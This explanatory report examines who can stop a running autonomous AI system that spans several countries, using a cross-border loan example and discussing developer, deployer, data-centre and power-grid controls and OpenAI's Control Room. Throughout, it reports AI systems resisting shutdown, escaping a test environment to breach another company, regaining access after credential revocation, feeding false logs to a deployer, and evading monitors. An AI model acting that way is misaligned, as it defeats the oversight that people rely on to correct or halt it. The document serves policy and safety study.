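# Who can stop an autonomous AI system that operates across borders

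## What it means to stop a running AI system, and where it can be done

An autonomous AI system is software that plans tasks and carries them out with only occasional human involvement. Companies use such systems to write and run code, deal with customers, place orders and move money. Stopping or interrupting one means halting, suspending or restricting it while it is running. Licensing and pre-release testing, by contrast, concern whether a developer may release a system.

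Who can stop a running AI system depends on who controls its parts, which may be in different countries. One company may train the AI in one country and run it on machines in a second, for a customer in a third that uses it on people in a fourth. Each country's authorities can give orders to some of these parties, but seldom all of them. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes how a US order against the American developer Anthropic cut British users off from two of its models without warning in June 2026.

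Politicians and journalists usually call any means of rapid shutdown a "kill switch". USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* uses the phrase for anything that could prevent or disrupt unwanted action by an AI system, from pulling a plug to building restraints into a chip. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) objects that the phrase makes stopping sound like a single mechanical act that turns a machine off. An AI system that acts in the world has several places where someone could halt it. Different organisations control these places, and a halt at one may leave the rest of the system running.

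### The parts of a system

The core of an autonomous AI system is a model, a trained network that takes in text or other data and produces outputs. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. The developer stores the network as weights, a large file of numbers, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run a copy. Some developers publish the weights, and they cannot control the copies of these open-weight models that others download. Other developers keep the weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet.

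The agent program is the ordinary software around the model. It sends the model instructions, reads the response and acts on it. To do this, it needs tools (other software, such as a browser, a database or a payment interface) and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program use an account or service). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its American, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts, adds memory, outside data sources and planning workflows to this list. It also warns that some agents can create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. The term "AI system" covers the model, the agent program, and the tools and accounts they use.

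Perez bases much of his legal analysis on the difference between a model and a program. A model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and the email goes out only if the program that holds the email account executes that request. This difference is relevant to the fear that a capable model might resist being switched off. Perez reports experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those experiments used contrived dilemmas, and a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios found a shutdown resistance rate of about 16%. In both settings, the model's output has no effect until a program executes it. Someone can therefore stop the program by revoking its credential, closing its account or cutting its connection,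 whatever the model outputs.

That reassurance holds only if people still control the program and what it can reach. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face.

Models are also replaceable. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the model is like an actor and the agent program like the stage. If one developer cuts off its model, the program can switch to another American company's model or, failing that, a Chinese one. Nguyen added that such a program may be only 20 or 30 lines long and can sit anywhere on the internet, so only shutting down the internet would guarantee stopping it. He may be right about a program whose location nobody knows, but he overstates the difficulty of stopping one that works for a known business, because it cannot open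 the firm's accounts without the firm's credentials.

The model and the program both run on computers, usually in data centres. Many firms rent this capacity as a cloud service, without handling the hardware themselves. They manage it through a control plane, the management layer that determines what runs, who has access and when the software changes. An administrator with the right permissions can use it to remotely shut down a server in another country.

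### The parties

The developer trains the model and usually controls its weights. The deployer is the organisation, such as a bank, hospital or shop, that uses the system for its own purposes. An infrastructure operator owns or manages the data centre, cloud service or network on which the system depends. A service owner, such as an email host or a payment company, receives and responds to what the agent program sends. This owner may have no contract with the developer and may not know that an AI system is using its service.

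AI regulation was designed around the developer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code are all based on the computing power a developer uses for training, and that none imposes a duty on inference. This made sense while a few laboratories ran a few very long computations. Once a model is in use, the company that trained it, the company that serves it to customers and the user who sends the requests are generally three different parties, with cloud providers as intermediaries. A regulator can use a training threshold to identify which developer to watch, but not to find out who is running the model at a given time, or for whom.

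*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a particular means of shutdown, who need not be the developer or owner of the technology. Who that is can be unclear even between two firms with a contract. When AI is built into ordinary business software, it is uncertain whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to shut it down, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*.

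### One loan, four countries

Suppose a US developer's model runs on servers in Ireland. A German lender uses the model to decide loan applications in Brazil and pays out the loans through a Brazilian payment service. The lender has no office in Brazil, and its agent program runs on a rented server in Frankfurt.

An applicant in São Paulo asks for 20,000 reais. The agent program in Frankfurt collects the applicant's data and sends it to the model along with the lender's rules. The servers in Ireland perform the calculations and return a few lines of text, which amount to an approval and a request to pay. The program reads the text and uses the lender's credential to send an instruction to the payment service in Brazil. The payment service moves the money.

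The point of computation is the physical and legal location where the model's calculations happen, which in this example is Ireland. A point of intervention is any place where someone can stop the system from producing outputs or keep its outputs from taking effect. The loan passes through several points of intervention across four countries.

| Who | What this party can halt | What continues regardless | Whose orders reach it most directly |
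|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (United States) | The model's answers, to this lender or to everyone | The agent program, which may turn to another model; payments already under way | United States |
| Operator of the model's servers (Ireland) | The machines on which the model runs | The agent program; the model too, if the developer moves it to other machines | Ireland, and perhaps the home country of a foreign parent company |
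| Lender (Germany) | The agent program, its credentials and the lender's own use of the model | The model, for all other customers; payments already under way | Germany |
| Operator of the program's server (Germany) | The server or the lender's cloud account | The model; the program too, if the lender restarts it elsewhere | Germany |
| Payment service (Brazil) | Payouts | Decisions on applications, including refusals | Brazil |

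The model runs entirely on servers in Ireland, but an Irish order could shut them down for all the model's other customers while the developer resumed service from a data centre in another country. Brazil hosts none of the computation, but it can stop the system from moving money by issuing an order to one local company. An American order has the longest reach. The developer is a US company and can remotely withdraw the model from the Irish servers, so US officials would need to deal only with a domestic company.

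The Irish row lists two countries in its last column because a data centre's location is only one of its ties to a state. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), distinguishes between territorial jurisdiction over a data centre, the nationality of its owner and the nationality of its chip supplier. If an American cloud company owns the Irish site, both the Irish and US governments have some power over it.

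A state has more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. For example, Brazil may regulate how a foreign lender treats Brazilian applicants, but its officials need Germany's consent to enter a server room in Frankfurt or compel anyone there to act.

The halt that Brazil can impose may be the wrong one. If the agent is paying out loans to fraudsters, blocking its payments at the payment service solves the problem. But if the agent is unlawfully rejecting applicants from poor districts, the block doesn't help them, because a refusal takes effect without a payment. It also keeps money from applicants whom the lender rightly approved. To end the refusals, someone has to halt the agent program or the model, or persuade the lender to stop using them, and the program, the model and the lender are all outside Brazil.

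Feldgoise and colleagues ask policymakers to work through much the same problem before ordering a shutdown. Policymakers need to know where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who is responsible for that intervention and how to contact them, and how anyone will verify that it worked. Each kind of intervention can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or sever many connections, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or everything in the building. Broader stops cause more collateral damage, but Feldgoise and colleagues accept that an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may call for a combination of them.

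Perez gives a more general list of at least six sites where someone could halt a running system. The company that provides the model typically controls two of them, the model itself and the servers it runs on. The deployer controls the interfaces through which the program reaches its tools, and either the deployer or a cloud operator controls the program's own server. The chip maker or a regulator might have some control over the processors, and a utility or the data centre can cut the electricity. Perez finds a gap at every site. For example, a program that loses one tool may retry, substitute another or take a different route, and cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need to reconstruct what happened.

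Stopping the system at any of the six sites does not undo what it has already done, such as sending messages or changing database entries. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. After shutting down the agent program, the German lender would therefore also have to telephone the payment service in Brazil with a list of transactions.

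### Systems that act and systems that advise

The lender's agent makes the decision itself, and money moves as a result. The same model could instead advise a loan officer, who would read its recommendation and decide. Gulf News makes the same distinction between a tool that drafts an email to a supplier and one that is allowed to send it. Perez treats autonomy as a matter of degree. At the low end, a tool only proposes an action for a human to approve. More autonomous systems act within well-defined subtasks or hand back control when they meet something unexpected, and the most autonomous run continuously, subject only to a human override.

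An institution can stop an AI adviser by no longer relying on its advice, an option it does not have with an autonomous agent. The lender can tell its loan officers to disregard the model's recommendations from the next morning. Nobody has to revoke a credential or find a server, and the American developer and the Irish data centre do not have to cooperate or even know about the decision. The model may continue to produce recommendations, but they will have no effect. A regulator with authority over the institution can order the same thing without any technical means of its own. A government that uses a foreign model for advice on benefits or policing can therefore stop it in the same way, and the supplier cannot prevent this.

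This works less well where the human decision has become a formality. Perez summarises research on automation bias, which is the tendency of people supervising a machine to defer to it even when it is wrong, and adds that people become less vigilant when a process rarely requires them to act. A loan officer who approves four hundred recommendations a day is not exercising much judgement, and harm may continue for a long time before anybody thinks to stop relying on the system. The institution also needs some other way to do the work. A lender that has dismissed its credit analysts can stop using the model only by ceasing to lend. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum of service during an AI-related interruption. He says neither existing continuity law nor the AI instruments impose this duty.

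### Capacity, authority and Perez's four questions

The capacity to stop an AI system is the technical ability to halt all or part of it. The authority to stop it is the legal right to do so, or to order someone else to. A person can have one without the other. In one documented case that Perez cites, a stranger with no authority over an agent changed his display name to match the owner's and told the agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges, and it did. In law, it is more common for an official to hold a valid order but have no means of carrying it out.

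Perez argues that any regime for stopping a technology has to answer four questions. The first, which he calls technical affordances, is what can be interrupted, at which site, how quickly and with what collateral harm. The second, interruption authority, is who may interrupt it, under what conditions and against whose objection. The third, epistemic triggers, is what evidence is enough to justify a stop. The fourth, epistemic standing, is whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop.

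His simplest case is the emergency button on an escalator. The button stops the machine at once, anyone present may press it, the danger is obvious, and no expertise is needed. Even this arrangement sometimes fails. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, although every rider had both the capacity and the authority to do so. The man died ten days later.

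For the loan agent, all four questions are hard. Its sites are in four countries, and several parties may each stop one part of it. The evidence is scattered. An applicant sees one refusal, the payment service sees the payouts but no refusals, and the developer may see requests without knowing how the loans turned out. Only the lender can see the whole pattern, and it earns money from the system. Perez finds this arrangement throughout the AI rules he surveyed, where the regulated firm mostly judges for itself whether the threshold for a stop has been met.

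His main claim, drawn from these four questions, is that agentic AI creates a mismatch between legal authority and technical capacity. The developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of a system, but none can stop it entirely, and no single actor, public or private, has the authority to do so. The actor with legal authority may lack the technical means, and the actor best placed to notice the danger may have neither. Even at a single site, different parties may hold the permissions needed for a lasting halt.

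The law can widen the mismatch by moving the duty to act to a party less able to act. Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a high-risk system has most of the duties, and a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on such a system or substantially modifies it. If the German lender did this with a system it had bought from the American developer, the provider's duty to take corrective action would pass to the lender, while the developer kept running the model. The developer would still owe the lender information and reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that these obligations are meant for certifying the system's conformity, not for stopping it.

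The strength of the claim depends on what counts as stopping a system entirely. If it means shutting off the model for every customer, ending every copy of the program and reversing every payment, no one could do it, but hardly anyone would need to. If it means ending the harmful activity, the German lender can do nearly all of this itself. It can revoke the credentials, shut down the server in Frankfurt and ask the payment service to hold pending payments. The mismatch is mild as long as the deployer is willing, competent and aware of the problem, but severe when the deployer profits from the harm, has lost control of its credentials, or is itself a government.

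Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring AI systems at inference, verifying what they do and enforcing limits on them, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use at a major provider. That finding applies when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. He rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater who checked seven of them agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two. The ratings cover only models that major commercial providers serve, so they are of little use for judging open-weight models on private machines, where there may be no provider to ask to intervene.

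The capacity to stop a system and the authority to order it stopped can belong to different bodies. A regulator may order a private firm to use a control it already has, and Perez proposes that the law require firms at each site to maintain such controls for this purpose. A state therefore needs to have within its reach a party that controls the right part of the system. In the loan example, Germany is best placed because both the lender and the agent program's server are there. The payment service is in Brazil, where the applicants live.

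## What developers, deployers and connected services can switch off

In the loan example, the developer, the lender and the payment service can each use software to stop part of the system's activity remotely. These controls usually work within minutes of a decision, and most leave the hardware free for other customers.

Feldgoise and colleagues group the ways to stop an AI system into "intervention levels", which range from chips and buildings to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners. The levels correspond only roughly to the layers of AI technology, and they are most useful for choosing how to stop a system in a given incident. If someone is misusing a commercial model, for example, the developer might restrict that person's access or block the agent program (a "harness") that sends the requests.

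### The developer's controls

The bluntest of these controls is to withdraw the model from service. A developer that keeps its weights private can do this from its own offices, wherever the servers are. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI serves its customers from fairly centralised infrastructure and already has systems for taking a model down. Withdrawal affects every customer at once, so if the developer withdrew its model because one lender's agent was paying fraudsters, hospitals and software firms would lose it too. The lender's program could still switch to another model, and withdrawal would not affect copies of an open-weight model. Withdrawal also cannot recall answers the model has already given, so the program in Frankfurt will still act on an approval that left Ireland a second earlier.

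Suspending an account is narrower. A customer's program sends an API key, a secret string that identifies it, with each request, and the developer can cancel one key without affecting the customer's others. If the German lender uses separate keys for loan decisions and customer-service chat, the developer can stop the loan decisions and leave the chat running. The suspension takes effect once the developer's servers start rejecting the key. But the customer may have another account, or may buy access to the same model through a cloud company that resells it.

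A developer can also block a group of users, such as those in one country, but only if it can tell who belongs to the group. A network address shows roughly where a user is, but users can disguise it. Nationality is harder to determine than location. When the US government told Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals from two models, the company had to withdraw the models from everyone.

Sorting requests by subject can be easier than sorting people. Perez describes how Anthropic released one of those models, Claude Fable 5, behind classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Such a restriction leaves most of the service running, but the classifiers make mistakes. A chemistry teacher's question may go to the weaker model, while a cleverly worded dangerous request reaches the stronger one.

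### The deployer's controls

The lender can end its agent program in Frankfurt like any other program, without anyone's permission, but finding all of it may take longer than stopping it. Perez uses "the program" as shorthand for what is usually several pieces of software, including an orchestrator that drives the model and connectors through which the model calls its tools. If the lender ends only the orchestrator, a connector may still hold a queue of instructions. Cloud services can also automatically restart a stopped program as if it had crashed. The lender therefore has to turn off automatic restarts, cancel scheduled tasks and look for any sub-agents running on other machines.

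Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product called Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test.

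Revoking credentials is often the better choice when the lender cannot find every copy of a program, because all the copies that rely on a credential lose access together. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes revocation as one function of a business kill switch, alongside isolating the agent from the rest of the firm's systems. Whoever manages a credential can revoke it. The lender's administrators control access to its databases, and the payment service can cancel the key it issued to the lender. A revoked credential may keep working for a few minutes if a service checks credentials only at intervals.

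The larger weakness is that a firm can revoke only the credentials it knows about. An agent that can read the firm's files may have found an employee's password there, and one with enough permissions may have created its own key. In July 2026, shortly before the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials and rebuilt the service they had misused, but agents regained internet access the same day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

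The lender can also leave the agent running with fewer powers. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or its access to tools. If the lender removes only the payment tool, the agent can still read applications and draft decisions for a loan officer. The change can take effect the next time the agent tries to use the tool, but payment instructions it has already sent will still go through.

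A soft stop is possible only if the lender has kept the permissions separate. If one credential lets the program both read customer records and move money, the lender must remove both powers or neither. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard catalogue of software risks, ranks "excessive agency" among the leading risks of applications built on language models. It recommends giving a system the narrowest permissions its task requires and having a person approve consequential actions. Perez objects, correctly, that these measures are preventive and cannot halt a system already running, but a firm that has adopted them can stop its agent much more precisely.

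A soft stop also leaves an agent free to look for other ways to finish its task. OpenAI found in testing that a new model built for long tasks often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. A lender that removes the payment tool should therefore check what the agent can still do with its email account.

### Refusal by an outside service

The Brazilian payment service can refuse a single instruction, hold large payments for a person to check, or cancel the lender's key. Refusal works at once, because the service has to process each instruction before any money moves. It also works when the lender will not cooperate or has lost control of its agent. Refusal cannot recover payments already made, and the agent may use a different payment service.

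A sudden run of loans to new accounts could be due to fraud or a successful advertising campaign, so the payment service would prefer to call someone before blocking the loans. In this case, it can call the lender because each instruction includes the lender's key. A website that receives thousands of strange requests from a rented server has much less information about who is responsible. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

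Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a remedy for this in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have an identifier that anyone dealing with the system could use to look up information about it. The proposal was partly meant to help people who don't know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues included identifiers in a larger set of shared protocols, which would also help people attribute an agent's actions to a user or company and reverse harmful actions.

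With such an identifier, the website's owner could contact the agent's deployer instead of blocking everything that came from the server. The owner would still depend on the deployer to attach the identifier honestly, and a criminal would omit it or copy someone else's. To prevent this, website owners would have to turn away agents without verified identifiers, which would require them to distinguish agents from human visitors.

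Inside a single company, management can make identifiers compulsory. OpenAI now does this for its research, where it uses them to stop individual jobs.

### OpenAI's alerts and automatic shutdown

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its most capable models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it generates text. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-priority alert, which pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

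Under this rule, staff should stop when they are unsure. OpenAI is still judging itself here, but it has at least committed to a default in advance.

The procedure is slow compared with the software it is meant to control. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging the activity, but even if every team met its target, an agent could continue for an hour before anyone paused it. That would be far too long in one of Perez's scenarios, where an agent sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being watched.

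In a letter to members of Congress on 2 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was developing monitoring that would respond according to the severity of the problem and, in sufficiently serious cases, shut down the activity without waiting for a person. It had not yet reached that goal. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* describes the letter, which Reuters reviewed.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, a job must obtain an identifier from Control Room before it starts and send it with every request for model output. The inference engine, which runs the model, then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if the job has been stopped. The article also reports that a monitoring system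 can send the stop instruction, so the automatic shutdown that OpenAI described to Congress now exists in some form for research.

Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to cut off a job. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that lets the engines avoid checking every request afresh. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research program may keep running after the stop, without further output from the model. The program could therefore still carry out instructions it had already received.

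OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because its research programs are scattered across many teams and change often, while the engines handle requests in a few uniform ways. This location also avoids relying on the model's cooperation, which matters because some models have resisted shutdown in tests. TechTarget similarly advises businesses to keep the kill switch in a separate control plane, where the agent cannot override or disable it. An agent with administrator rights over that control plane could undo its own shutdown, so the business must also deny it those rights.

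Control Room would have no control over a job that bypassed the checked engines. The Insider, a Russian-language news site, reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

However quickly Control Room works, something has to trigger it. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and has not disclosed how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped legitimate work. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the company already knew what that incident looked like.

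Anthropic has reported less reassuring figures for its own monitoring. Axios describes a test with 40 simulated attacks, each run through the monitor ten times. The monitor missed 20 attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Perez cites a much better result from Dhodapkar and Pishori, whose simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Their study concerned agents that drift into violations through small, reasonable-looking steps, whereas Anthropic's attacks were designed to test the monitor. A company may therefore be able to catch a careless agent in time but still miss one that hides what it is doing.

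### Why an orderly halt can be safer

If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. A research experiment can usually wait, but an agent halfway through a financial transaction may leave the accounts in disorder if its model stops responding.

Perez compares this problem to shutting down a chemical plant. A running plant controls heat, pressure and reactive materials, so cutting the power abruptly may cause an explosion or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore plan a sequence of steps that brings the plant to a safe state, a defined condition in which it no longer poses that danger. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing it to a controlled stop first.

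An industrial plant has several layers of protection in case one fails. Operators respond to alarms first. If a measurement crosses a set threshold, sensors and valves shut the plant down automatically, and relief valves and physical containment limit the damage if the shutdown fails. Many plants are also designed to move towards a safe state when they lose power. In 2017, however, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram its safety controllers. An attacker who could reprogram a central AI shutdown system might prevent it from stopping anything.

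Perez notes that a stopped AI system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop must deal with each of them. Suppose the German lender's program handles a loan in four steps. It records the approval, sends a payment instruction to Brazil, receives a confirmation, and enters the payment and a repayment schedule in the lender's ledger.

The lender abruptly shuts down the server while 50 loans of 20,000 reais each are in progress. The program has approved 30 of them but has not sent payment instructions. It has sent instructions for another 15 and is waiting for confirmation. For the last five, it has received confirmation but has not updated the ledger.

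The payment service carries out the 15 outstanding instructions because nobody has told it to stop. Twenty borrowers now have a total of 400,000 reais that the ledger does not show, and the lender has no schedule for collecting repayments. If the lender restarts the program the next morning, it will find 50 approved loans with no recorded payment and may pay all of them. The same 20 borrowers would then be paid twice, costing the lender another 400,000 reais, unless the payment service recognises the duplicate instructions.

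In an orderly halt, the lender would first stop accepting applications and put the 30 unpaid loans on hold. It would then wait for the 15 confirmations, update the ledger for all 20 paid loans and cancel any scheduled tasks. It would revoke the payment credential and shut down the server only after finishing these steps. Here, a safe state means that the ledger matches the payments and nothing remains in a queue.

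The right order depends on why the lender is stopping the agent. If the 15 outstanding payments are going to fraudsters, the lender would lose 300,000 reais by waiting for confirmation, so it should immediately ask the payment service to hold them. The lender may need the payment credential to do this, so revoking the credential first could remove its quickest way of cancelling the payments.

An orderly halt also requires that the agent program still follow instructions. If the lender can no longer trust it, the lender should cut off its access at once and repair the accounts afterwards. The lender can make that repair easier by preparing a separate, conventional program that compares the ledger with the payment service's records. That program would need its own credential and should not rely on the model.

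The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state". Perez criticises such rules for rarely specifying what counts as a safe state. A general law could hardly define a safe state for every lender, hospital and factory, but a regulator could require each deployer to define its own before using an agent.

### Contracts and private discretion

Private companies hold most of these controls and often decide for themselves when to use them. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says some companies already ask their AI vendors for a contractual right to have the AI stopped. These companies can no longer just shut the software down themselves, because it does not run on their own premises. Larger companies may not know when a vendor has activated an AI feature in a product they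 already use.

Bhargava advises customers to plan a graduated response, from slowing a system down to turning it off completely. They also need to decide in advance when and how they would use each option, so that they can limit harm without disabling a system they have invested heavily in.

A stop clause is useful only if the vendor can carry it out. A vendor that can disconnect customers individually could promise to stop the lender's agent within ten minutes of a request and pay damages if it failed. A vendor that can only shut down the service for everyone would be much less willing to promise this. The clause would give no rights to the applicants in São Paulo, who have no contract with the vendor.

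Providers can also restrict a service against a customer's wishes. For example, after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's armed forces came to rely on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones. She said SpaceX had never intended the service to be used as a weapon, and she did not attribute the decision to a government order.

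Later that year SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that he had refused an emergency request to activate Starlink as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Musk was refusing to extend the service, whereas the limits on drones restricted a service that Ukraine was already using.

Ukraine could protest and negotiate, but it had no direct authority over an American company's satellites. A government that relies on a foreign AI model could face similar limits on how it uses the model. But it might find a replacement more easily than Ukraine could have found another satellite network, if its agent programs can work with a different model.

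## Stopping the machines: data centres, power, networks and chips

Software controls work only if someone still controls the software. If a developer cannot reach a copy of its model, or a deployer has lost control of its agent, someone may have to stop the machines or cut them off from the outside world. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently cut the machines' electricity both quickly and lawfully.

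The paper arranges the responses to an out-of-control AI system in six escalating steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection or credential revocation | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
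| 3 | Model shutdown | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Facility shutdown | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operator | Someone misses a connection, or the legal power is unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

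Rungs 1 to 3 rely mostly on the software controls of developers, deployers and cloud companies. Colgan and colleagues see signs from testing that agents may be able to evade monitoring, and agents have already obtained credentials that their operators did not know about.

### An agent on leased servers

Colgan and colleagues describe an invented case in which someone might want to cut the power. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed model for private use and fine-tunes it (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, a building whose operator rents out space, power and connections to many companies. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines.

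Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account. It begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The developer cannot shut down this copy of the model, and nobody has a complete list of credentials to revoke. The firm could still switch off its leased machines, but it has no reason to think it should. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could deliberately cause this situation by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. In that case, the failure of several controls at once would be less of a coincidence. However, the scenario assumes that an agent can fool its deployer for weeks while hundreds of victims investigate. A hospital's security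 team would probably use its own logs to trace some of the activity back to the firm.

The paper identifies five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. It considers only US domestic authority and leaves out international coordination. It also assumes that the agent is running on identifiable hardware and cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

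### Finding the hardware

To stop a machine, an official has to know which building it is in. Machines used for training a model are easier to find than those used for serving it (running the finished model for users). Training a leading model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, whereas one copy of the finished model may need only a few.

By a standard approximation, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model's weights) for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and its training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model to have high-impact capabilities (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

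If training lasted 100 days, it used 10²³ operations a day. An agent that reads and writes ten million tokens a day with this model uses 2 × 10¹⁸, so 50,000 such agents would match the daily computation of the training run. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training, so the difference in hardware is smaller, but still very large.

Running a model requires at least enough memory to hold its weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a few high-end chips in a single server. A company with millions of customers needs many such servers, but a rogue agent would not need as many.

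There are therefore many more places to search than places that could have trained the model. CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity* reports on a study of 403 very large American data centres, using data up to April 2025. The study's lead author says that more than twice as many now operate, with another 2,000 planned or under development. Even that count leaves out smaller colocation buildings and company server rooms, either of which could house the server in this example.

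Existing monitoring methods work best on large training runs. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but this was in cloud systems whose users were not trying to hide their activity. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, though they cannot distinguish AI from climate modelling or other heavy computing. A single server would barely change an office building's electricity bill.

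The US electricity industry is also drafting rules that would require the owners and operators of large computing sites to register. Wharton (2026) reports in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* that the draft covers sites of at least 50 megawatts with a high-voltage connection. The rules are meant to keep the grid stable, but the register would also give officials a list of contacts at the largest sites.

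Billing records are more useful for finding an agent on a small site. Cloud companies already record which customer uses which chips and for how long. In the Brown case, the firm pays for its leased machines under its own name, so investigators who suspected the firm could use the contract to find the building. They would have no such record for a private machine running a stolen or open-weight model.

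Investigators also have to find the hardware before the system moves. Copying 100 gigabytes of model weights takes about 80 seconds at ten gigabits per second. To move this way, an agent would need access to the weights, which most agents lack, and suitable chips at the destination. An agent program that calls somebody else's model can move without either.

### Shutting down the facility

A data centre operator can stop a customer's machines without access to the software on them. In the Brown case, the operator would look up which racks the firm leases, switch off their power circuits, disconnect their cables and prevent anyone from restarting the machines. These circuits lie downstream of the building's batteries and generators, so backup power would not keep the machines running. A willing operator with staff on site could probably do this in minutes.

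An operator may be unwilling to shut the firm down, because the firm is a paying customer whose logs look clean and the operator might face a claim for damages if it made a mistake. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is then through the courts, which takes time. A judge would want evidence, and the firm could honestly produce records that contradict it.

With a court order and physical access, officials could switch off the same racks themselves. Unlike cutting the building's electricity, this would leave other tenants' machines running. The officials would still need someone to tell them which racks to switch off.

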